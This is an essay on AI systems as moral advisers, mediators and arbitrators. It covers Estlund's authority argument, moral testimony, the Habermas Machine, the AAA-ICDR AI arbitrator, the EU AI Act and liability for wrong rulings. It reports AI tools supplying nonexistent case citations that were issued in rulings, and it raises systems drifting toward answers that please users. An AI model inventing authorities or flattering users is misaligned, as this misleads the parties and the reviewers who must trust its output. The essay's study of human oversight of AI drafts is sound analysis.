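When people disagree about what is right, rather than about the facts or the law, even someone who had studied an arbiter's rulings for years might be unable to tell whether they were good. For example, a sister and brother, Ruth and Martin, might disagree about whether to keep their 81-year-old mother on a ventilator after a massive stroke. Her doctors agree that she will almost certainly never regain consciousness, though the ventilator could keep her alive for a year or more. She left no written instructions, and the law lets her two children decide together. Ruth wants to stop because she thinks it is degrading to keep her mother's body going without any prospect of awareness. Martin wants to continue because he thinks her life is worth protecting whether or not she is aware of it.

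Most real quarrels of this kind are partly about facts. If Martin expected his mother to wake up, an AI system might settle the matter by explaining the brain scans. But these two already accept what the doctors say. A second surveyor could inspect the roof in the dispute over the leak, but no further examination of the mother could show whether unconscious life is worth prolonging.

### Marking the arbiter's past answers

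Suppose a hospital wants to show that an AI system can decide such cases, and tests it on 100 old ones. Two panels of ethicists, one sharing Ruth's outlook and the other Martin's, each judge what the right answers are. They agree on 70 cases, mostly involving patients who could recover and wanted to live. The system matches both panels on those 70 and sides with Ruth's panel on the other 30, so it scores 100 by her panel's answers and 70 by Martin's. Martin has reason to trust it even less than that score suggests, because in his view it got every case like his mother's wrong.

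The siblings can't easily rely on credentials either. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on moral theory, so people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about who the experts are.

Penalties for wrong rulings would not make an arbiter more careful in a case like this one, because the panels disagree. Reviewers from both panels could still penalise it for ignoring the scans, contradicting itself or refusing to hear Martin. Reliability can therefore rule out bad arbiters in a moral dispute, but it can't show both siblings that a particular arbiter will answer their question correctly.

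### Knowing best and being in charge

Even if an AI system did know that stopping was right, Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, would deny that this gave it authority over Martin. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but he calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate, for example, comes mainly from the patient's consent, and neither sibling has agreed to obey the system.

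Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He does not require actual consent, because hardly any government could then have authority. Many mistaken views qualify, but some do not, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, Estlund argues, it wouldn't follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Martin's respect for unconscious life is neither crazy nor vicious, so it qualifies. If an AI system's claim to decide rested on rejecting that view, the system would have no authority over him, even if he was wrong. For the same reason, a system that assumed his view would have no authority over Ruth.

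The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". If a third sibling sided with Ruth, a vote of two to one would not prove Martin wrong. Caplan also suspects that the appeal to acceptability is circular. The charge has some force here, because anyone who classes Martin's view as unreasonable removes his objection, and the expert may then rule over him after all. Estlund leaves the details of the list open, so a lot depends on who draws it up.

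The political philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. This takes power away from the incompetent without claiming that expertise alone entitles anyone to it. A hospital could likewise exclude Ruth if she arrived drunk or refused to read the medical notes, but that would leave the decision to Martin or a court, not to an AI system.

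Estlund does think some people can rightly be in charge, and his model is the jury. A jailer has a duty to hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury made a mistake. The verdict creates this duty partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials better than chance at finding the truth. A coin toss would be just as fair to both sides, but Estlund thinks it could not justify the same authority. The builder and the homeowner might sensibly toss a coin for their last $3,000, but most people would be appalled if Ruth and Martin tossed one to decide whether their mother lives.

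He adds that a procedure can bind people who never agreed to it, if refusing would have been wrong. Martin might well be wrong to reject every way of settling the question while his mother lies on a ventilator, but he would hardly be wrong to reject an AI system if a court could hear the case instead. The system could bind him only if it were part of a procedure that people with his outlook and people with Ruth's could both accept, for reasons both could see.

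### Taking someone's word for what is right

Estlund's argument is about who may give orders, but philosophers also disagree about whether people should believe another person's moral verdict. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses verdicts given without reasons, which she calls pure moral testimony. In one of her examples, a woman named Eleanor starts to wonder whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend and simply accepts the friend's answer that it is. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd to take the friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

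Hills thinks Eleanor may gain knowledge this way but lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out the answer in similar cases. If Ruth understands why stopping is right, she can say whether it would still be right if her mother had brief moments of awareness. If she has only an AI system's word for it, she would have to ask again. Hills also holds that people deserve less moral credit when they do the right thing merely because someone told them to. She allows that deferring is sometimes acceptable, since some people judge so badly that they would do better to follow advice.

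McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, sees a difficulty for people who think there are moral facts. We readily defer to experts about scientific or geographical facts that aren't obvious. If some moral facts aren't obvious either, some people are presumably better at discovering them, and deferring to these people should seem just as natural, but it doesn't. One reply, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that moral deference looks suspicious because the other person usually seems no better placed than we are.

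Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is anything special to explain about moral testimony. People ask for moral advice all the time, often because they don't trust themselves to be impartial. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to seek more money from the richer set of parents. The couple will have to pay for whatever the parents don't, so they have an interest in thinking the request fair.

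Ruth and Martin could have the same reason to ask someone else. Perhaps their mother's care takes $9,000 a month from their inheritance, and Martin lives in her house without paying rent. Ruth then gains if treatment stops, and Martin may gain if it continues. An AI system has no share in the estate, so its lack of a stake is an advantage here.

In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch goes further and argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer, because they ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If Ruth thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of being right and her adviser has an 80 per cent chance, insisting on her own judgment doubles the risk of wronging her mother. Wanting to work things out for herself seems a poor reason to take that extra risk.

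The argument depends on where the 80 per cent comes from. Ruth might trust a friend whose judgment she has watched for 30 years, but the two panels show how hard it would be to establish such a figure for an AI system. Deferring might not end the dispute either. If Ruth follows a hospice doctor and Martin follows his priest, each may be acting as Sliwa recommends, but they would still disagree.

Hills does not object to advice that comes with reasons, as long as the listener assesses them. An AI system can supply reasons at any length, but good arguments do not prove that its judgment is good. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a language model through a tournament in which it judged its own moral arguments. The model became more decisive and gave fewer caveats, but its moral judgment did not improve. If Ruth and Martin were choosing between two advisers, they could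 easily mistake that confidence for wisdom.

### An adviser that starts from the user's values

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would work out what a user's own values imply, using more information than a person could gather. It would be as dispassionate as Firth's ideal observer, but because it would reason from the user's principles, it would not have to choose between rival moral outlooks.

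This could help the siblings. If Martin is a Catholic, the adviser could tell him that his church does not require every possible treatment and allows people to stop one whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits. If he hadn't known that, learning it might end the dispute. But if both siblings have thought their views through, the adviser will tell Ruth to stop the treatment and Martin to continue it, and each will return to the dispute with better arguments.

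According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, MedEthEx, an early program that advised doctors, learned from the verdicts of one medical ethicist and could not learn from two who disagreed.

Giving the adviser the mother's values seems more promising, since she is the patient. She went to Mass every Sunday and once said she never wanted to be a burden. Someone still has to decide how much each fact counts, and the siblings are likely to disagree about that too.

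### How people rate a machine's moral advice

People think highly of AI moral advice when they don't know its source. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies published in 2025 by Danica Dillion and colleagues. In the first, 501 Americans rated moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, slightly above those of other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than that of the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and about equally nuanced.

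GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of the difference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar criticism of an earlier experiment in which 299 Americans compared GPT-4's answers with those of students (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*).

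In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They surveyed MBA students, members of the public, and a small expert panel of academics and clergy. Across all three groups, people who saw both pieces of advice without labels preferred GPT-4's to Appiah's 57 per cent of the time. The experts leaned the same way, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

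A second experiment, with 642 people, tested how knowing the source affects their choices. Participants who had not yet seen any advice chose AI over a human expert for 27 per cent of the dilemmas. Those who read both answers chose the AI's for 47 per cent when the answers were labelled and 54 per cent when they were not. The first group was asked whom they would rather ask, while the others were asked which answer was more useful, so the rise from 27 to 47 per cent may partly reflect the change of question. The seven-point difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups better measures how much the labels themselves discouraged people from choosing AI.

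*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports greater distrust of AI advisers than of human ones in four studies with 2,604 participants. The first study gave 1,008 people in Britain dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find a group in hiding. They then read advice either to kill one person to save more or to refuse to kill, from an adviser described as a human expert or an AI system. People trusted the AI adviser less than the human one even when both gave the same advice. When people agreed with the AI adviser, they were more likely to expect to disagree with it next time than when they agreed with a human.

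Participants also tended to distrust utilitarian advisers, who favour whatever does the most good overall, when killing one person was the means of saving the others. The distrust remained after Myers and Everett accounted for participants' own opinions, so disagreement with the advice does not fully explain it. In a later study, almost half of the 377 participants picked the adviser who always chose the greater good as the one most likely to be an AI.

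Some models have given people reason to expect this. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others. GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini said yes 40 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that a change of model could change the advice a family receives.

Myers and Everett worry that developers might steer their systems away from utilitarian answers to win trust, even where those answers are right. There is little to stop them on moral questions. People would soon catch a tax adviser that told them what they wanted to hear, but the hospital's system could drift towards whatever families like, and there would be no list of correct answers to check it against.

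The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that language models tend to favour inaction in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" more often than "yes". If Ruth asks whether they should stop the ventilator and Martin asks whether they should keep it running, both may hear "no", and each would then have an argument for the other's side.

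### A machine that drafts the agreement

Ruth and Martin could instead ask an AI system to help them find something they can both accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built such a mediator and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down an opinion. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system presents a draft with wide predicted support, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

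In experiments, 5,734 people in Britain discussed social and political questions. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference for the AI statements at just over 56 per cent and notes that the statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

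A group can endorse a general statement about public policy without having to act on it, but the siblings must decide whether their mother's ventilator stays on. Both would sign a statement that she deserves dignity, and it wouldn't settle that decision. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and colleagues, explains that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, which may fall short of what they deeply believe. It adds that a statement can also set out where a group agrees and where it doesn't, which might be more useful here. The siblings may find that they agree about pain relief, a visit from the priest and keeping money out of the decision, and that they differ on just one point.

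If the mediator does propose a solution, its designers' choices can determine which one the siblings see. Suppose it predicts how strongly each of them would support three drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Draft | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in two days, once relatives have visited | 9 | 4 |
| Continue for three weeks, then stop unless she improves | 6 | 6 |
| Continue without a time limit, but add no new treatments | 2 | 9 |

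A mediator that seeks the highest total will propose the first draft, with 13 points, while one that prioritizes the less satisfied sibling will propose the second. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of scores, but its designers also had to choose how to combine them.

Critics have objected to such choices in general. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts, Palomo Hernández argues that a system's target, training data and way of combining opinions all contain a view of what discussion is for. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to aim at consensus in this way. Martin might sign the first draft because he is exhausted and has been offered no other, and the system would record a success.

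*Habermolt* (2026) takes the idea further by letting AI representatives deliberate for people, who would otherwise spend a lot of time reading and replying. That could suit a city consulting thousands of residents, but it would work much less well for the siblings, who will have to face each other at the funeral and may need the conversation as much as the decision.

### Proposing and deciding

A mediator needs much less standing than a judge of morals. If Ruth and Martin both accept the three-week draft, their promise to each other binds them, just as it would if a friend or a hospital leaflet had suggested the draft. The mediator doesn't have to know what an unconscious life is worth or have anything to lose. The siblings also keep the moral burden that Susienka wants a decision-maker to carry, because they make the decision and will have to live with it. An AI system that ordered the ventilator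 turned off would take that burden from them. It would also need a right to overrule Martin, which neither its accuracy nor its impartiality could give it.

But proposing also gives a mediator power, because it chooses which options to mention, in what order and in what words. "Let her go" and "withdraw life support" describe the same act, but a grieving son may respond to them very differently. When participants' views converge, as they did in the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, it may be because they understand one another better or because they have stopped resisting a fluent text, and we can't tell which from the convergence alone. The siblings would be safer if they could see all three drafts, knew how the mediator had chosen between them, and could each correct its account of their view before the other read it.

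Being free to refuse protects Martin more than Ruth. The ventilator stays on for as long as they disagree, so he gets what he wants by saying no. Ruth has more reason to compromise, however good her arguments are.

If the siblings never agree, someone will have to decide, most likely a court. Like Estlund's jury, the court can base its authority on a procedure that both siblings have reason to accept, without claiming to know better than they do what a life is worth. An AI system could help the court by setting out each side's case. But if the judge also reads the mediator's draft and sees that Martin turned it down, she may think him unreasonable and rule against him. He would then lose for refusing a proposal that was supposed to bind him only if he accepted it.

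## Requiring a human to answer for the decision

A court that asks an AI system to set out each side's case still makes the decision itself. Some arbitral bodies and courts go further and let AI draft the ruling, as long as a person reviews the draft and issues it under their own name. This human signatory can face discipline, lives under the same law as the parties and may feel how seriously the ruling affects them. The arrangement seems to supply what the AI system lacks, but a signatory who merely approves drafts may supply very little of it.

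### An award drafted by AI

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards. It handles two-party construction disputes that are decided from documents, without a hearing. Both parties must opt in; otherwise, the case goes through the association's ordinary process.

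Suppose the builder and the homeowner with the leaking roof both agree to use the system. They submit the contract, the invoices and photographs of the roof. The system summarises each side's claims, and each party checks the summary. According to AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*, the system then identifies the main issues and produces an analysis, which the parties can also approve or edit. It then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, considers the parties' comments, revises the draft if necessary and signs the final award.

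AAA-ICDR says it trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. By its own figures, the tool saves 35 to 45 per cent of the cost and 20 to 25 per cent of the time, but these figures do not measure whether the awards are right. The association planned from the start to add other industries and larger claims, and later multi-party and cross-border disputes. In early 2026, when it announced in *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the tool had won a prize, the tool still handled only two-party construction cases, with expansion expected later in the year.

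How often the human arbitrators change the winner or the sum would be a more useful figure than the savings. But if they almost never changed either, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might not be checking them.

Having the parties check the summary is a safeguard, because the homeowner knows best what she meant to argue and can catch an omission that an arbitrator would miss. But suppose the builder had promised by email to replace the metal strips around her chimney, and the summary describes her complaint only as "incomplete work". If she has no lawyer, she may approve it without noticing that it leaves out the promise, which is her best point. An arbitrator who relies on the summary won't notice either, so he needs to read the email himself.

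A reviewer is most useful when his mistakes are unrelated to the system's, but training on past awards can teach the system its reviewers' mistakes. If construction arbitrators have tended to allow too little for hidden leaks, the system has probably learned to do the same, and an arbitrator from the same profession will find its figure normal.

### Rulings that cited invented cases

Courts have begun to decide what should happen when the person who signs a decision has done too little to reach it. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the ruling as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

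Osman, a centre that provides adult care for Quebec's public health system, claimed about $1,225,000 for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. Its agreement with the health authority required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The notice came nearly three years after the authority refused to pay, and in August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. He cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award in support. Nobody could find the article, and the court decisions and the award do not exist. He cited no other authority for his own conclusions.

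A Quebec court cannot overturn an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Justice Martin Sheehan noted that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, so a real case supported the arbitrator's result. Sheehan still set the award aside because he concluded that the arbitrator, who had relied entirely on fictitious authorities, had probably delegated his power to decide. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his decision.

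That inference may be wrong, because Jeanniot had heard the parties for half a day and might have made up his mind before asking an AI tool for supporting cases. That would have been careless, but the decision would still have been his own. But Sheehan's ruling quotes an earlier appeal judgment, according to which judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. On that view, an arbitrator who decides first and then has a machine supply the justification has skipped part of deciding.

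The Quebec Superior Court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it said an award might survive if the use was slight or concerned a minor point. It also accepted that decision-makers may use clerks and research assistants, provided they remain responsible for the reasons. The arbitrator must therefore control the reasoning, even if someone or something else types it.

South African judges faced a similar problem in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a dispute between divorced parents over whether their two children should stay at a private school. An acting judge had ruled for the mother. Lawyers on both sides agreed that his judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, quotations that belonged to other cases and a case that does not exist. In July 2026 the High Court in Johannesburg still upheld his order. Two of the three judges found the order correct and declined to discuss AI.

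The third, Judge Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately that judicial authority "must remain human, accountable and transparent". She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She then reconsidered the case under real law, reached the same result as the acting judge, and said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for investigation.

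The same month, the Supreme Court of India took a stricter line in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). It set aside a company tribunal's ruling that relied on invented precedents, and the appeal decision that had confirmed it. It declared that courts must set aside a ruling if even "an iota" of such material enters the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result. The court still resolved to adopt AI to assist adjudication, while asserting "total and absolute control" over the process and keeping a human in the loop at every stage.

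The Indian rule is simple to apply, because nobody has to work out whether a fake case changed the outcome. It also gives judges who want their rulings to stand a strong reason to check them. Cancelling a ruling gives the losing party a remedy, but it is a poor way to penalize a careless signatory, because much of the burden falls on the winning party. Under the Indian rule, the mother in *FJL v TGO* could have lost an order that three judges thought right, because of errors that neither side's lawyers had made. In Quebec, too, the parties to a dispute that began in 2021 had to choose a new arbitrator in 2026.

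All three courts were dealing with invented precedents, which are unusually easy to catch because anyone can look up the reference and find a different case there, or none. In South Africa, though, the father's lawyers did this, not the court that had issued the judgment. *The right to a human judge*, Webber Wentzel's commentary on the case, argues that such a right is difficult and perhaps impossible to enforce, because judges' deliberations are confidential and a litigant cannot get evidence of how a judge wrote a judgment.

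The difficulty will grow as AI systems make fewer mistakes of this kind. If the Quebec arbitrator's draft had cited five real authorities, his award would probably have stood, even if he had contributed no more to it. The parties still would not have received the decision they were entitled to, and they would have had no way of finding out.

### Rules that reserve the decision for people

The European Union's AI Act takes the same position as these courts, but regulates the tools in advance. Its preamble says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" (*Recital 61*). The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also classes systems as high-risk if they are meant for similar use in arbitration and other private procedures whose outcomes have legal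 effects for the parties.

*Administration of justice and democratic processes*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, classifies a system that drafts judgments, or decisions on small claims, as high-risk. A system that transcribes hearings, removes names from judgments or assigns cases according to judges' workloads is not high-risk. Having a judge review every draft does not change the classification. Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not exempt them from the rules. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

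None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets 2 December 2027 as their starting date for high-risk systems in the justice field. The rules cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that adopts a drafting tool in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the rules apply. A private arbitration body that does the same might never have to comply.

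China's Supreme People's Court set a rule in December 2022 that AI may only assist in trials (Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*, 2026). The court again called AI auxiliary to judges in its March 2026 work report (Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, 2026). Guidelines described by SRIBD, a research institute in Shenzhen, state that AI "shall not replace judges in exercising adjudicative functions". In September 2026 the court issued 24 further provisions on disputes involving AI, some of which cover its use in court proceedings (IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*).

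AI already helps draft judgments in China, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas*, which covers criminal justice, describes training in AI there as neither mandatory nor systematic. A judge with sole power to decide may still not know what kinds of mistake to look for in a draft. South Africa's judiciary has no AI guidelines of its own yet, but the High Court of South Africa reports that judges resolved in 2026 to finish a policy that separates administrative uses from judging.

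### How much a reviewer adds

The court cases show that signatories sometimes miss glaring errors, and the Indian ruling had survived an appeal. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because they include only mistakes that someone found and took to court. They also leave out every bad draft that a signatory corrected before anybody else saw it.

The benefit of review depends on how many wrong drafts the signatory corrects and how many correct ones she spoils. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 awards and gets 100 wrong. The signatory corrects 60 of these but spoils 18 of the 900 correct drafts, or 2 per cent. The parties then receive 58 wrong awards instead of 100, so the review is well worth having.

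Now suppose a better system gets only 20 wrong. The same signatory corrects 12 of them but spoils about 20 of the 980 correct drafts. The parties receive about 28 wrong awards, eight more than if she had signed everything unread. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of drafts that are wrong, h is the share of wrong drafts that the signatory corrects, and f is the share of correct drafts that she spoils. As e falls, she needs stronger grounds to change a draft. Her work also becomes duller. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, she reads 49 correct drafts for every wrong one, and her attention will probably slip at times.

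Counting errors gives a $500 mistake the same weight as a ruinous award. A signatory who reliably stopped the worst mistakes might be worth having even if she introduced a few small ones. But if she approves everything, the parties get the same rulings the system would have given them by itself.

An institution could measure h by planting faulty drafts in its signatories' work and withdrawing any approved ones before they reached the parties. If signatories caught only 15 out of 50, they would be missing most errors of that kind. The result would depend on which errors were planted, since an invented case is much easier to spot than a misread clause. To estimate f, the institution could include drafts that several experienced arbitrators had independently judged to be right.

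### Time, documents and freedom to disagree

A signatory can't tell whether a draft has left something out unless she knows what is in the file. Caixin Global reports that Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, wants judges to go through the details of a case personally instead of relying on AI summaries. Reading the file personally limits how much time AI can save. Suppose an arbitrator works 20 hours on a construction dispute, 12 reading the documents and eight deciding and writing. If she still reads everything and takes two hours to check an AI draft, she saves six hours, or 30 per cent. A service that saved 80 per cent of her time would leave her four hours for the whole case, so she could not read most of the file.

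The AAA-ICDR's figures cover the total cost and length of a case, not how its arbitrators divide their time. But if an arbitrator earns a low flat fee for each AI-assisted case, he is not paid for extra hours spent reading the documents, so he has the same reason to skip them as the arbitrator who had to decide whether to visit the roof.

The order of work probably matters as well. A signatory who has read a fluent draft favouring the builder may find it hard to imagine an equally good one for the homeowner. She could guard against this by writing down her provisional decision and main reason before she opens the draft. Another safeguard would adapt Volokh's suggestion that a program write the best opinion for each possible result. If the system gave her both opinions without revealing which it rated higher, she would have to choose between them instead of simply approving a draft.

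A court can also reverse the roles and have the machine check the judge's work. One tool in the AI Act Service Desk's examples compares a judge's draft judgment with the case file and points out factual questions that the draft does not address. The Commission would exempt it from the high-risk rules as long as it does not suggest how to answer those questions. This arrangement keeps the discipline of writing reasons, which Sheehan valued, and the machine does not become less thorough after many files. But it saves much less time, and courts usually want AI in order to save time.

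A signatory also needs to be able to disagree without being penalized for it. If she has to write a page to justify changing a draft but nothing to justify approving it, approval is easier. It is also safer, because she can share the blame with the system for a mistake she approves but not for one she introduces. Requiring the same short explanation in both cases would remove some of the imbalance.

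Close supervision could strengthen or weaken judges' review of a system's suggestions. The Supreme People's Court Monitor describes a unified platform for China's courts that allows "full-process" supervision of each case. Supervisors could use records from such a platform to find judges who approve every draft within a minute. If they instead treated each departure from the system's suggestions as a possible fault, judges would soon stop departing from them.

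### What comes with the signature

Having a human sign the decision has some benefits even if she reviews it poorly. A disciplinary body has a named person to question, as the Legal Practice Council does in South Africa. The signatory is also subject to the same law as the parties, so, at least formally, there is reciprocal exposure: she could be judged under that law too. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson valued this exposure in the people who do the judging, and a juror who signs a machine's verdict has not judged anyone, even though she could one day stand trial herself.

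Accountability in Bovens's sense requires the person who signs a ruling to be able to justify it, which she cannot do if she knows only that the draft looked reasonable. A practical test is whether she could defend the ruling to an appeal court without the system's help. The Quebec arbitrator could hardly have done that with the authorities he cited.

Even a signatory who fails this test may face few consequences. American judges keep their immunity from suit, as in *Phillips v. Parlade*. Opperman wrote that in South Africa the easy response to misconduct by an acting judge is to decline to reappoint him. That puts no finding on the public record and does not protect the clients he may take on when he returns to legal practice.

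Moral burden is the easiest of these things to lose. A judge who approves 60 drafts in a morning will probably feel it no more than the judge who hurried through 60 eviction cases, and her orders will look the same as if she had read every file. Public opinion is unlikely to make courts pay for slower review, since people in experiments rated rulings about as fair when a human had barely looked at them as when one had reviewed them carefully.

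Routine approval can also protect the wrong people. Suppose a court's managers buy a drafting system and allow a judge three minutes for each case. She misses an error, and a family loses their home. Disciplining her would satisfy the demand that somebody answer for the decision, but the next judge would still have only three minutes for each case. Neither the managers who chose the system and set the timetable nor the company that sold it would have lost anything.

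## Appeal, liability, deposits and audits in place of a personal stake

It seems unfair to blame a signatory for a bad draft if her managers gave her three minutes to check it, but it may not be clear who else deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes in a manual what it will do, so the operator is responsible if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But neither of them can predict how a machine will behave if it keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Such a lift has to make mistakes to learn, and its manufacturer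 could not have foreseen this one.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers are not to blame if they took proper care and warned the army that it might choose the wrong targets. The officer who launched it accepted a risk, as he would in ordering artillery fire, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame him as the machine chooses more of its own targets. Blaming the machine makes sense only if someone could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because the least we owe an enemy is that someone can answer for his death. A court that evicts a tenant presumably owes her at least someone who can answer for the decision.

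But a court can control its arbiter better than Matthias's manufacturer controls the lift, because an AI arbiter does not have to learn on the job. Its operator, meaning the court or company that runs it, can test one version, leave it unchanged for a year and keep a record of every ruling. Nobody can foresee which rulings will be wrong, but the operator may know that about seven in 100 will be. If it knows this and still uses the arbiter for 10,000 rulings, it has chosen to impose about 700 wrong ones.

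Matthias does not think such statistics settle who is responsible, because a system with a good average can still err in a particular case. He is right that the operator is not to blame for a tenant's eviction in the way a bribed judge would be. But people can owe compensation without being to blame, and an operator that took a known risk and kept the fees plausibly owes it.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates these two problems. He thinks the law can fill a gap in compensation fairly easily, but that a gap in retribution is harder to fill. To compensate victims, the law can make people pay for harm without proof of fault, make one party liable for what another does, or use a public fund. But he cites psychological research suggesting that people also want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it, and when a robot causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves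 to suffer. He fears that people will then pick a scapegoat or lose respect for the law. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

Danaher considers making a company's senior managers answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops. As a warning, he cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Allies executed Yamashita for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

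The retribution gap is narrower in courts than on battlefields, though. A human judge who honestly misreads a lease doesn't deserve to suffer for it, so there is no gap when an AI system makes the same mistake. The gap arises only when the ruling would have been wicked or reckless if a person had made it, as when Judge Stump ordered a girl sterilised without a hearing. For ordinary mistakes, it would be enough to correct them, compensate the people they harm and make them rarer.

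### Appeal to an independent decider

An appeal can replace a wrong ruling with a right one. Justice Powell thought this kind of remedy made judges' immunity tolerable. But it only works if the tenant knows about the ruling, understands the reasons for it and can afford to appeal, and if the eviction is put on hold until the appeal is decided. Sparks and Jayaram would let either a person or another automated system hear appeals, but they point out that a first decision has consequences even if it is later reversed.

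The second decider also needs to make different mistakes from the first. A copy of the same system will probably misread the same clause in the same way, and a rival company's system may too if it learned from the same past rulings. A human judge is more independent than either.

Even a perfect appeal court can leave the remaining errors unevenly spread. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 housing disputes and gets 100 wrong, 50 against landlords and 50 against tenants. The landlords have lawyers and appeal 40 of the rulings that wrongly went against them, while the tenants appeal only ten. If every appeal succeeds, the number of wrong rulings halves, but 40 of the remaining 50 are against tenants.

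To avoid this, a court could review every ruling that causes someone to lose their home, and a random sample of the rulings that nobody appealed. The court would have to pay for these reviews itself.

### Making the operator pay

An operator that never pays for wrong rulings has little financial reason to prevent them. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, explain why existing law may not make it pay. A negligence claim generally requires proof that someone was careless. Product liability may not apply to software or services, and may require proof of a defect, which is hard to find in a complex system. An arbiter that is right 93 times in 100 may not be defective. A legislature could avoid these difficulties by making the operator pay whenever an appeal court finds a ruling clearly wrong, even if no one was careless. Liability should be limited to clear errors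 because an operator should not have to pay for awarding $7,000 where another reasonable arbiter would have awarded $6,500.

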